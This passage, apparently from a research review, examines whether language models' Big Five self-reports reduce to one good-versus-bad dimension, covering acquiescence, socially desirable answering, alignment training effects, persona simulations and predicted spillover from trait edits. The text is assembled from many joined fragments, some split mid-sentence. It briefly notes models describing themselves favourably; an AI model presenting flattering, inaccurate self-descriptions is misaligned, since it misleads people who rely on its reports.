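With a correlation of .92, a model 0.17 points above average on one trait will probably be about 0.16 points above average on another. This pattern is reliable across models, but the difference in any one model is tiny. The average of all models is much more useful for predicting a particular model's self-reported agreeableness than that model's position on the shared dimension.

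The other 97% could include both differences between traits that all models share, such as high Agreeableness and low Neuroticism, and random variation from one answer to the next. If it were all random, a single score would be a very poor measure of a model, and even an average over 30 administrations would have a reliability of only .48. Single scores on two traits could then not correlate above .03, because unrelated noise would obscure what they share. The .92 would have to come from averaged scores or from a statistical model that corrects for noise.

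A few unusual models can also produce a very high correlation. In an invented sample of 244 models, 234 average 4 on each of two desirable traits, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and no correlation between the traits. The other ten give the neutral answer to everything and score 3 on both. Across all 244 models, the two traits would correlate at about .94. If the total standard deviation were 1 point, differences between models would make up about 4% of the variance.

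This example is realistic, since Meyer and colleagues found that five of their 56 models gave the same number for every item. Base models could have a similar effect. Zierahn and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of models, and if both kinds entered the factor analysis, the gap between them would have contributed to the correlations. One could check for both effects by recalculating the correlations for aligned models alone, excluding those that barely respond to item content.

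### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45 questionnaires covering emotions, values, thinking styles, relationships and well-being as well as the Big Five. They presented one item per request and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first component of these scores accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next two for 12.0% and 6.8%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had a correlation with the first component above .50 in absolute value.

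The analysis used one score per model from each questionnaire, including the BFI-2, which normally gives five trait scores. Because it didn't include the five traits separately, it doesn't show that the Big Five collapse into one dimension.

That number is not an ordinary trait score either. In ordinary scoring, the test's authors decide in advance which items to reverse. Plisiecki and colleagues instead estimated a weight for each item from the models' own answers:

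questionnaire score = sum of (weight × standardized answer)

The weights come from the strongest pattern in the answers, or from the first factor after rotation, whatever that pattern or factor happens to be. Here are two invented models that differ only in how readily they agree:

| | "Has a soft heart" | "Is respectful" | "Is cold" (reversed) | "Is rude" (reversed) | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
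| Model P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ordinary scoring flips the last two answers, so both models get a neutral 3 for Agreeableness. But if a whole sample varies in this way, all four answers rise and fall together and get weights of the same sign. Model P then scores high and Model Q low, and the "Agreeableness" score measures how much a model agrees with the items. Balanced keying does not prevent this because the calculation ignores the keying.

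The sign of such a score is also arbitrary, since reversing all the weights would describe the pattern equally well. Scores from the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire meant to detect flattering self-descriptions, correlated at .910 in absolute value with the first component. This may not be strong evidence for social desirability, because the weights came from the models' answers and the score may not measure what the inventory measures in people.

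Models can even give patterned answers when there is nothing to measure. One of the questionnaires, Gavagai, comes from research on a "measure of nothing", yet its first factor accounted for 27.9% of the variance in its eight items.

The study's separate analysis of the BFI-2 is more relevant to the Big Five. Across the 39 models that answered all 60 items, the first component accounted for 30.4% of the variance. Random answers from 39 models would give about 8%, so the models share a substantial dimension, but more than two-thirds of the variance lies outside it. The study's rule for choosing the number of dimensions kept 11, but that count is not trustworthy, because the same rule kept 30, the maximum possible, for each of two other questionnaires with complete answers from 31 models. The analysis also used answers without reverse-scoring, so a habit of agreeing could account for part of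 the first component.

### Claims of inner experience and flattering answers

To find out what the 47.1% component represents, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties, including how much an item concerns inner experience and how favorably agreeing with it portrays the respondent. For 289 of the items, the researchers could then test which properties predicted the item's correlation with the component.

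Two of the six properties mattered when all were analyzed together. Items about inner experience correlated more positively with the component (a standardized coefficient of .233), and socially desirable items correlated more negatively (−.406). High-scoring models therefore tend to claim more inner experience and endorse fewer flattering statements. Command R7B scored highest, at 8.05, and GPT-5.4 Pro lowest, at −10.34.

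If the component were purely a good-versus-bad dimension, as in the s × d model, only an item's desirability should affect how it relates to the component. Desirability alone accounts for about 15% of the variation between items in this relationship (the square of its correlation, −.385), and all six item properties together account for 22.1%. Noise explains some of the remainder, but not the separate effect of inner experience.

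One item, about closing one's eyes and easily picturing a remembered scene, shows how the two tendencies can conflict. A model whose training favors flattering answers might agree with it, while a model trained not to present itself as human might disagree.

Several Big Five items have the same problem. The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human, which usually made their answers more alike. The variance between models on a typical item was about 2.5 times as large under the neutral prompt as under the human one, and for "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" it was 13 times as large. Models apparently describe a typical person as soft-hearted but differ in whether they describe themselves that way. A low Agreeableness score could therefore mean that a model describes itself as unkind or that it avoids describing itself as a person. But the ratio was also high for an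 item about being persistent, so avoiding claims about feelings can't be the whole explanation.

The direction of the response scale may have made the component look more mixed than it is. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire about reactions to reward and punishment. These items include acting on the spur of the moment and feeling hurt by criticism. In the standard version, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept this numbering, the negative correlations mean that models that score high on the component agree with these items.

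The high end would then be fairly coherent, because models there would endorse items about impulsiveness and hurt feelings as well as emotional overwhelm, which has one of the strongest positive correlations. The coefficients for inner experience and desirability would probably also be too small, because these items would have entered the calculation with the wrong sign. The corrected pattern would fit a good-versus-bad dimension better than the published pattern does, but it would also be a better fit for a dimension of answering like a troubled human.

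### Five factors from items written for language models

Questionnaires for people ask about parties, chores and moods, which may give models little to differ on except how they handle such questions. Juan Manuel Contreras avoided this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by asking models about their behavior as assistants, with items such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

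Contreras started from 12 topics, such as hedging, refusing requests, apologizing and warmth, and wrote 20 rating items for each, about half of them reverse-keyed. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 items found five factors:

| Factor | High scorers say that they | Share of item variance | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapt, structure their answers and engage | 8.0% | 1.49–3.79 |
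| Deference | stay in scope and withhold judgment | 7.8% | 1.01–1.98 |
| Guardedness | are cautious and refuse ambiguous requests | 5.5% | 2.77–4.67 |
| Boldness | are original, confident and opinionated | 5.0% | 2.12–4.44 |
| Verbosity | add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 4.9% | 1.81–4.35 |

Responsiveness comes closest to a general evaluative factor. Contreras calls it a broad "good assistant" factor, and its items come from 11 of the 12 topics. One would expect this breadth if some models simply describe themselves more favorably than others.

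Its share of the variance is barely larger than Deference's, but this is weaker evidence against a dominant dimension than it seems, because Contreras rotated the factors. Rotation chooses new axes that make the loadings easier to interpret, and it can divide one large dimension among several correlated factors. The correlations between the factors are therefore more informative than their shares of the variance.

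Most of these correlations are weak. The strongest are .38 between Deference and Verbosity and −.35 between Responsiveness and Boldness. Reversing Boldness makes all ten correlations positive, with an average of .17. The comparable average for the human Big Five, after correction for noise, is .31. A general dimension in this questionnaire would therefore be weaker than the disputed one in people.

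One end of the dimension would combine responsiveness with deference, caution, wordiness and a lack of boldness, so the dimension would not clearly run from good to bad. Some of these traits sound like those of a good assistant, but every model scored below 2 on a five-point scale for the deferential self-description.

The correlations between the models' total scores differ from the factor correlations, but they do not favor a single dimension. Deference and Guardedness correlate at −.64 in the total scores but at .09 in the factor analysis. Total scores and factors are different measures, but such a large gap makes it hard to say how these two characteristics are related. Responsiveness and Boldness correlate negatively in both calculations (−.63 in the total scores).

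Contreras's design may have weakened any evaluative factor. Contreras avoided self-deprecating wording and softened other items to reduce the pressure to give a desirable answer. Bäckström and colleagues found that neutral wording reduced the correlations between traits in humans. The final questionnaire also contains only the 100 items that loaded clearly on one factor, and items that reflect both a general and a specific dimension are less likely to meet that requirement.

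The number five is also less certain than the replication figures suggest. The factors were almost identical in the first and last 15 runs, but both halves used the same 25 models. This shows that those models answer consistently, but other models might produce different factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the match for Verbosity fell from nearly perfect to .61, where 1 means identical. A common statistical method for choosing the number of factors gave 19, which Contreras rejected because most of them were small and seemed to reflect the method.

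The same models also completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. None of the 25 correlations between the two sets of scales was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Responsiveness had its largest correlation with Extraversion, at −.47. If one evaluative dimension lay behind both questionnaires, models high on Responsiveness should also have scored high on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness and low on Neuroticism. With only 25 models, however, the study could easily have missed moderate correlations.

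Here too, models agreed with many of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed Extraversion items alike, which gave the scale an alpha of only .167. Contreras therefore used only the forward-keyed items for Extraversion, so the score still reflects the models' tendency to agree.

A further test was whether other observers recognize the "good assistant". The models responded to 20 everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at only .18 with the human ratings (.26 after correction for noise), but at .53 with ratings from three AI judges. In people, a factor that appears in self-ratings but not in other people's ratings usually indicates a halo effect. The result for models fits that interpretation, but it does not explain why AI judges agree more with the self-descriptions.

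These results favor several dimensions over one, at least for questions about how assistants behave. They are compatible with the Big Five nearly collapsing into one dimension, because a questionnaire only measures the differences its items cover. Two models might both rate themselves as kind and reliable but report very different habits of refusing requests or adding disclaimers.

### Training that moves the average

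Comparing a base model with its aligned version can show what alignment training contributes to the flattering profile. Zierahn and colleagues made such comparisons and found a systematic shift toward socially desirable traits.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, give more detail on six pairs of small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each. Every model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, under different system prompts and levels of randomness. The researchers then tested which scores predicted whether a set of answers came from a base or an aligned model:

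| Trait | Coefficient | Odds of being aligned, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | × 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | × 2.1 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 (not significant) | × 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 (not significant) | × 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | × 0.30 |

Aligned models were more open and agreeable and less neurotic. The paper also describes them as about 1.5 standard deviations higher in Openness, but this seems to treat the coefficient, which describes a change in odds, as a difference between averages.

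The result for Conscientiousness doesn't show that training left the trait unchanged, because each coefficient measures what a trait adds to the prediction once the other scores are known. If Conscientiousness rises together with Openness and Agreeableness, it may add nothing even though its average has gone up.

Some of the shift may come from learning to answer questions at all. If a base model's ratings barely depend on the content of the items, balanced scales will put it near the midpoint on every trait. Any training that makes it respond to that content will then move its scores, even if the training never rewards a favorable self-description. The desirable direction of the shift must come from something else, such as the examples of helpful assistants that developers use in training.

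### Training that changes the correlations

Alignment training can make the traits correlate across models only if it shifts some models more than others, because an equal shift in every model leaves the correlations unchanged.

Suppose that base models average 3 on both Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no correlation between the two. Training then moves each model part of the way toward a target of 4.5 on both:

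| Training | Average on each trait | Standard deviation between models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every model moves 60% of the way | 3.9 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Models move 60% of the way on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points | 3.9 | 0.37 | .64 |

Even and uneven training produce the same average scores. If training moves all models toward the target to the same degree, the models become more alike and the traits stay uncorrelated. If it moves some models further than others, a general evaluative factor appears, because the models that moved further are closer to the target on both traits. Neuroticism, with a target of 1.5, would then correlate at −.64 with the other traits.

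Training could also raise correlations by making answers less random. If two traits truly correlate at .60 but the reliability of each score is .50, the observed correlation will be .30. Raising both reliabilities to .80 increases the observed correlation to .48, even though the true correlation hasn't changed.

Han and colleagues found that aligned models gave less variable answers than base models on every Big Five trait except Agreeableness. They report the reduction as 40% in the text and 60–66% in a figure caption. The Big Five were also more strongly linked to self-regulation in aligned models, where self-regulation rose with Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion and Agreeableness and fell with Neuroticism. In base models, only the links with Conscientiousness and Agreeableness were statistically significant.

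A general evaluative factor would produce this pattern of signs, since self-regulation is also desirable. But less random answers could also have strengthened the links. The analysis pooled 27 sets of answers from each of six models, so the links may partly reflect how one model's answers change with the prompt. Links between the Big Five and a sixth scale also don't show how strongly the five traits correlate with one another.

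Another statistic in the paper suggests that the traits had not collapsed in these models. The researchers checked how well the other five scores predicted each score, using the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a score's variance that the other scores predict. All the values were below 2, so R² was below .5 and no two scores could correlate above about .71, well short of the .92 that Zierahn and colleagues found. Noise in the individual answers could explain part of the gap, and the check covered base and aligned models together.

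The largest comparison of correlations before and after training provides some evidence against a collapse. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* found that scales of distress and of warmth correlated less strongly in post-trained models than in base models. These were not Big Five scales, but the result suggests that training can weaken a common dimension if that dimension consists mainly of agreement. Training could also strengthen an evaluative dimension, so the overall correlations might rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

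Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that their 47.1% component comes from post-training, which may teach models both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human. They cite *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) in support. But their sample included no base models, so they could not test the idea, and models from the same company often scored far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. The researchers take these gaps as a reason to doubt that companies shape the dimension deliberately. The gaps could still come from post-training if a company trains its models differently, but they could also come from differences in model size or in how much a model reasons before answering.

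The evidence that alignment training shifts average trait scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it creates a single dimension. A direct test would take many pairs of base and aligned models, subtract the base score from the aligned score on each trait, and correlate the changes across pairs. If the models that gain the most Agreeableness also gain the most Conscientiousness and lose the most Neuroticism, training contributes to a general evaluative factor. Six pairs are too few, but a sample as large as the one in *Personality Without Persons* might contain enough. The size of the changes would also indicate how far each trait could move back if a later edit undid some of the alignment training.

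## Whether the traits separate when one model plays many people

Zierahn and colleagues found that the traits nearly merge when compared across models, but a single model may still distinguish them. Correlating the traits across the personas that one model plays can test whether it does. If the traits separate, the model can represent a kind but disorganized person, even if it never describes itself that way. If they merge, the model may represent people in general along a good-versus-bad dimension.

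### An early negative result

Sühr and colleagues first measured how readily three models agree with items when they play nobody in particular. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, they calculated

agree bias = average of forward-keyed items − average of reverse-keyed items

The agree bias is 5 − 1 = 4 for a respondent who answers 5 to everything and about 0 for a consistent one. It is exactly twice the bias in the later model by Meyer and colleagues. On a 50-item IPIP questionnaire, the agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which corresponds to a shift toward agreement of 0.3 and 0.75 points per answer. Of about a million people who had taken the questionnaire online, 89% had a lower agree bias than GPT-4, and fewer than one in 200 matched the other two models.

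The second experiment used the BFI-2 and 100 short persona descriptions, such as a vegan who works in marketing, practices yoga and meditates. Each model answered as every persona, once with each item in a fresh chat and once with its earlier answers visible. In a third setting, without personas, the researchers fixed the first answer at one of the five options and let the model continue. Every setting produced 100 questionnaires.

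People's answers to the BFI-2 form five components, one for each trait, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends. None of the models showed this pattern in any setting. GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and the other two models did not. In the third setting, Llama 2's answers formed two components instead of five.

The personas may partly explain the result. A description of someone as a vegan who meditates gives little indication of whether they finish their work on time, so the model had little basis for varying Conscientiousness. A hundred respondents is also a small sample for 60 items. Sühr and colleagues supported the result with a formal test of the five-trait model, in which GPT-4 scored .53 to .58 on a fit index where .95 is acceptable. But people also fell short, scoring .71 on a different questionnaire, so poor fit is not unique to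 language models.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, also had trouble separating the traits, which correlated so strongly in one set of persona answers that the five factors could not be recovered. With another set of personas, though, GPT-4's loadings resembled human ones for every trait except Neuroticism.

### Consistent scales that measure the same thing

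Sühr and colleagues found high alphas in the same data that failed to separate into five traits. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose two traits have four items each, and any two items of the same trait correlate at .50:

| Correlation between items of different traits | Alpha of each scale | Correlation between the two scores | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| .15 | .80 | .24 | .30 |
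| .50 | .80 | .80 | 1.00 |

Alpha is the same in both rows because it depends only on the items within a scale. In the first row, the traits are about as distinct as the human Big Five. In the second, an Agreeableness item correlates as strongly with a Conscientiousness item as with another Agreeableness item, so the two scales measure the same thing.

To look for this problem, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, had nine recent models simulate real survey respondents. They subtracted the average correlation between items on different scales from the average between items on the same scale. This difference is .35 in the first row above and 0 in the second. On a US Census Bureau survey, it was about .20 for people but between −.09 and .07 for the four models with usable results. These were not Big Five scales, but the result shows that the problem still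 occurs in models newer than those of 2023.

Simulated answers can match the human distribution for each item and still give the wrong correlations between traits. For a Big Five questionnaire, Chidichimo and colleagues built a control without a language model, which drew every answer separately from the human distribution for that item. Its trait correlations were off by .17 on average. A second control that also preserved the relationships between items was off by only .04.

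### Five clean traits without a general factor

*The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024) is the clearest early counterexample to Sühr and colleagues' findings. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 short personas, most without any Big Five vocabulary, and GPT-4 Turbo completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire ten times for each persona. The averaged answers separated cleanly into five components, one per trait.

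The correlations between the traits were less human. This table compares them with the averages from the 2010 meta-analysis of 212 samples, after flipping Neuroticism into Emotional Stability:

| Average correlation | GPT-4 personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Among Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability | .27 | .30 |
| Extraversion with Openness | .05 | .31 |
| Between these two groups of traits | −.09 | .18 |
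| All ten pairs | .03 | .23 |

The three stability traits correlated with one another about as strongly as they do in people, but there was no sign of a general evaluative factor above them. For example, more extraverted personas were less conscientious (−.26), and more open ones were less emotionally stable (−.29).

The personas were still very favorable on average. "Does a thorough job" averaged 4.89 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Almost every persona GPT-4 invented was a hard worker, so Conscientiousness varied too little to correlate much with the other traits.

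The clean components are weaker evidence of separate traits than they appear, because each trait had only two items and they were near-opposites, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". When both items are in one prompt, a model can produce a clean component just by answering them consistently. The model also rated the person rather than answering as that person, which may make its answers less flattering.

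*Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026), a newer study with equally short scales, compared 111 Italian students with GPT-4 Turbo and found neither clearly separate traits nor a general factor in the model's answers. When the model repeatedly answered as an unspecified Italian student, most trait correlations were close to zero, apart from an inflated one between Conscientiousness and Agreeableness. Specifying the student's age, gender, field of study, housing and work status made the answers more varied, but some correlations had the wrong sign, especially those with Neuroticism.

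Carpi and De Vincenzo report that the model's trait correlations weakly resembled the human ones without persona details (*r* = .37) and hardly resembled them with those details (*r* = .08). However, five traits give only ten correlations to compare, and with ten pairs *r* must reach about .63 to be statistically significant. The drop from .37 to .08 is therefore weak evidence that personas reduced the resemblance.

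Richer descriptions of each person seem to help the traits separate. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models real people's survey answers or background details and had them predict those people's Big Five responses. They then grouped items whose answers were correlated. Gemma 4 31B recovered the five traits whatever information it received, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one condition. No model matched the human loadings, which measure how strongly each item is tied to a trait. More than half of the items differed significantly, often because they were tied more strongly to their trait in the simulated answers. In a second data set, the human answers mixed items from Agreeableness, Openness and Neuroticism, so five separate groups are not always the right target.

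### Exaggerated correlations or a halo

Some models reproduce the human pattern of correlations but exaggerate it. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025), models received people's Big Five scores and predicted their answers on other psychological scales. The correlations between the predicted scales were about 1.41 times the human ones. Part of this could be because models answer less randomly than people. But *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* corrected the human correlations for noise, and models with at least 7 billion parameters still exaggerated them by a factor of 1.19 to 1.39. Among the larger models, the exaggeration was stronger in the versions trained to follow instructions.

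A halo could produce much the same pattern, because flattering traits already correlate positively in people and a halo strengthens those correlations. The two explanations imply different correlations for flattering traits that are unrelated in people. Multiplying a correlation of zero by 1.41 still gives zero, whereas a halo makes the two traits correlate positively.

### Trait values supplied as numbers

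Instead of describing personas in words, Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, fed trait scores directly into two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate five trait scores for each of 15,775 people from their answers to a 50-item questionnaire.
2. Leave the language model's own weights unchanged and train a small add-on that takes in the five scores, so that the model predicts those people's answers to 30 of the items.
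3. Draw new sets of five scores with the same averages and correlations as the human scores, and sample answers for each simulated person.

They compared the simulated and human loadings with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 for identical patterns and counts as fair from .85. The results for Qwen were:

| Respondents | 20 items left out of training | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model without trait information | .28 | .23 |
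| Model with the traits stated in the prompt | .46–.50 | .61–.63 |
| Model with the trained add-on | .85 | .81 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | .99 | .98 |

The add-on recovered much of the five-trait structure, least well for Neuroticism. Because it learned from real people, this is not evidence that the model would separate the traits unaided. The second row is a closer test of that, and it shows a weak structure, though a model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. The language model did contribute something, since congruence fell to .40 and .28 when Milano and Marocco replaced it with a simple network that received a numerical summary of each item's text.

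### Could a halo explain grit and leadership?

Milano and Marocco also gave the simulated people questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, which were not used in training. The correlations between these scores and the Big Five resembled published human correlations, with an average similarity of .87. But a simple halo pattern, with a plus for each desirable trait and a minus for Neuroticism, reached .82.

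They therefore turned to multiple regression, which estimates what each trait contributes while holding the other four constant. These are the average coefficients across ten trained versions:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grit | .16 | **.36** | .14 | .14 | −.18 |
| Leadership | .25 | .26 | **.44** | .16 | .08 |
| Self-esteem | .17 | .27 | .29 | .16 | −.29 |
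| Procrastination | −.06 | −.37 | −.22 | −.07 | .35 |

Conscientiousness had the largest coefficient for grit in all ten versions, and Extraversion had the largest for leadership. Milano and Marocco argue that a generic halo cannot make one trait dominate in this way.

For a single outcome, a halo alone can make one trait dominate the regression. Suppose grit depends only on a halo, with a loading of .7. Conscientiousness loads .8 on the same halo and the other four traits load .5, with Neuroticism reverse-scored. The regression then gives Conscientiousness a coefficient of .38 and each of the others .11, which is close to the grit row. Conscientiousness dominates because it is the best measure of the halo among the five traits, even though it has no link of its own to grit.

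Conscientiousness has the largest coefficient for grit, but Extraversion has the largest for leadership. If one halo were behind both, their coefficients would have the same proportions. Neuroticism also contributes .35 to procrastination but almost nothing to leadership. One good-versus-bad dimension can't produce all of this, so the simulated people must differ in at least two ways.

This result is fairly modest because the questionnaires overlap in content. Grit means perseverance, which is close to Conscientiousness, and the leadership items also cover assertiveness, a facet of Extraversion in the BFI-2. The result is better evidence that the model keeps those two traits apart than that it can predict anything beyond them.

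A halo is still present alongside the separate traits. For grit, Milano and Marocco compared the simulation with 4,029 people who had answered the same items. Grit and Openness correlated at .08 in people but at .37 in the simulation. Exaggerating the human correlation by a factor of 1.41 would raise it only to .11, so the higher correlation looks more like a halo.

### Correlations that researchers put in themselves

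Milano and Marocco found that the simulated trait correlations closely followed the human pattern (*r* = .95), but they acknowledge that this is circular because they drew the trait scores from the human correlations. The personas in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* also came from a human correlation matrix. This is harmless for checking whether a questionnaire recovers each profile, but trait correlations calculated from the personas' answers would not show that the models had reproduced the structure of human personality.

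The wording of the personas can also introduce correlations unnoticed. De Winter and colleagues had GPT-4 write four more sets of 2,000 personas. Asking for realistic people changed the trait correlations little, while asking for Big Five vocabulary or film characters changed them more. The film characters also varied about four times as much in psychopathy as the original personas. A cast of heroes and villains could easily produce a good-versus-bad dimension that reflects films more than how the model represents personality.

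A single demographic detail can lead a model to infer others. Zhang and Ma point out that telling a model someone is 65 may lead it to assume things about their health, income and retirement.

Drawing the five trait scores independently would remove the correlations that researchers put in on purpose. If the flattering traits then still correlate at .30 in the answers, the model, its training or the questionnaire must have added the correlation. The same result is uninformative when the inputs already correlate at .30. Milano and Marocco have released their trained models, so anyone could run this test by changing only how the trait scores are drawn.

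## What a single evaluative dimension would predict when one trait is edited

Correlations across models, or across the characters one model plays, show which traits go together, but not what happens to the other traits when someone edits one. An edit that makes a model more anxious might also make it less kind and less reliable, or it might leave both traits unchanged. The correlations are compatible with either result. Hunter and colleagues use the term "spillover" for changes in traits that the edit did not target.

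The worked examples and predictions below are my own reasoning from the one-factor model. Published work on factor models supports some of the steps, but most of that work is about people.

### Two ways to raise Neuroticism

Take the one-factor model again, with each trait score in standard deviations from the average model:

trait = loading × common factor + own part

The common factor is now a model's position on the good-versus-bad dimension, and each trait's own part is the remainder. If, for example, the loadings are .8 for Agreeableness, .8 for Conscientiousness, .6 for Openness, .5 for Extraversion and −.7 for Neuroticism, then Agreeableness and Neuroticism correlate at .8 × −.7 = −.56.

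If an edit raised Neuroticism by one unit entirely through the common factor, the factor would have to fall by 1 / .7 = 1.43, which would lower Agreeableness by .8 × 1.43 = 1.14. If the edit raised only the part of Neuroticism that the factor doesn't account for, Agreeableness would stay the same.

| Change when Neuroticism rises by 1 | Through the common factor | Read off the correlation | Through its own part |
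|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −1.14 | −.56 | 0 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.14 | −.56 | 0 |
| Openness | −.86 | −.42 | 0 |
| Extraversion | −.71 | −.35 | 0 |

The correlation describes how much less agreeable models are, on average, when they score one unit higher on Neuroticism. A model can score higher because it is lower on the common factor or because it is higher on the part specific to Neuroticism. On average, the factor accounts for 49% of the extra Neuroticism (the squared loading). If an edit raised Neuroticism by one unit entirely through the factor, Agreeableness would change by −1.14, and 49% of that is −.56, the correlation. The correlation therefore predicts the spillover correctly only if 49% of the edit's effect on Neuroticism comes through the factor.

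Real edits could fall anywhere in this range. If Agreeableness drops by .40, about 35% of the edit acted through the factor, so Openness should drop by .30 and Extraversion by .25. If they don't, a single common factor can't explain the spillover.

These units are based on differences between finished models, which may be small. If the standard deviation between models is 0.17 points, as in the earlier example based on Zierahn and colleagues' results, raising Neuroticism by one point on a five-point scale is a change of almost six standard deviations. Hardly any finished models differ that much, so loadings estimated from them may not hold for such a large edit.

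### Why a factor that fits may not respond to an edit

*Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* (van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla, 2017) gives an example of how different causal structures can produce the same correlations. If A causes B and B causes C, the three variables can have the same correlations as when B causes both A and C. But changing B changes A only in the second case.

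In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022) apply the same idea to factors. A factor may describe the correlations well even if outside influences act directly on individual scores. If every influence acts through the factor, the ratio of an intervention's effect on a score to that score's loading must be the same for every score. In the example above, this ratio is −1.43 for all five traits when the edit works through the factor.

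VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested whether one underlying satisfaction could explain how all five items on a life satisfaction scale relate to mortality. A single factor fits the scale well. In data from about 13,000 people, higher scores on four of the items were associated with a 15% to 28% lower risk of dying in the next four years. The fifth item, about changing almost nothing if one could live life over, had almost no relationship with mortality. The test clearly rejected the single-satisfaction explanation.

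*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) reports a similar result from 1,091 Scots who took ten cognitive tests at about age 70. One general factor described the scores well, after allowing for extra links between some of the tests. If schooling raised general ability, it should have raised each score in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor, but the best model linked schooling directly to seven of the tests and not to the general factor. The researchers controlled for intelligence at age 11, but the study was observational.

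The closest human parallel to editing one trait is a three-month smartphone coaching program that Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) analyzed in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*. Among 110 people who wanted to become more extraverted, even the facets of extraversion changed by different amounts. Self-reported sociability rose by 0.89 standard deviations, but energy level rose by only 0.20 and assertiveness by 0.12, and neither of these smaller increases was significant. Only about a third of the people who started the program completed the second questionnaire, so the effect sizes may not apply to everyone.

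Missing spillover is not evidence against a common factor. In *Effects of cognitive training on the structure of intelligence*, Protzko (2017) points out that in a hierarchy the general factor influences the narrower abilities, but not the other way round. Training a narrow ability should therefore leave the others unchanged. In a separate analysis, Protzko found that memory training improved memory and reasoning training improved reasoning, but neither transferred to the other or to general intelligence.

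For the same reason, an edit that changes only the part specific to Neuroticism is weak evidence about whether a common factor exists. A better test would edit the factor itself. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* comes close by instructing models to fake good, which means making a good impression, without naming a trait. With the loadings above, this instruction should raise Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Openness and Extraversion in the ratio 8 : 8 : 6 : 5 and lower Neuroticism by 7 on the same scale.

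The factor may also describe differences between models without corresponding to anything inside any single model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor derived from differences between people does not justify causal conclusions about any one person.

The largest component of models' internal trait representations is a candidate for such a factor. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that this component ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive in all three models it analyzed, with the traits that developers want in an assistant toward one end. However, four components were needed to account for 70% of the variance in two of the models, and seven in the third, so an edit could also move a model in many other directions.

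### What the spillover table should look like

This table shows what would happen if every edit raised its target by one unit and worked entirely through the common factor:

| Edited trait | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Openness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1 | 1.00 | .75 | .63 | −.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 | 1 | .75 | .63 | −.88 |
| Openness | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1 | .83 | −1.17 |
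| Extraversion | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1 | −1.40 |
| Neuroticism | −1.14 | −1.14 | −.86 | −.71 | 1 |

Desirable traits rise and fall together, and Neuroticism moves the other way. Each row is also a multiple of every other row, because all the edits move the same factor and differ only in how far they move it. If an edit also changes the part of its target trait that is separate from this factor, the target's cell no longer fits the pattern, so the comparison between two edits should use only the three traits that neither edit targeted. For edits to Agreeableness and Neuroticism, these are Conscientiousness, Openness and Extraversion, which should change in the ratio 8:6:5 under both edits.

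Proportional rows show that the edits share one dimension, but not that this dimension runs from bad to good. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five activation edits were meant to change different traits, but the main effect of each was to make the model act more autonomously, which is not clearly good or bad. Researchers therefore need to decide which traits count as desirable before they look at the signs.

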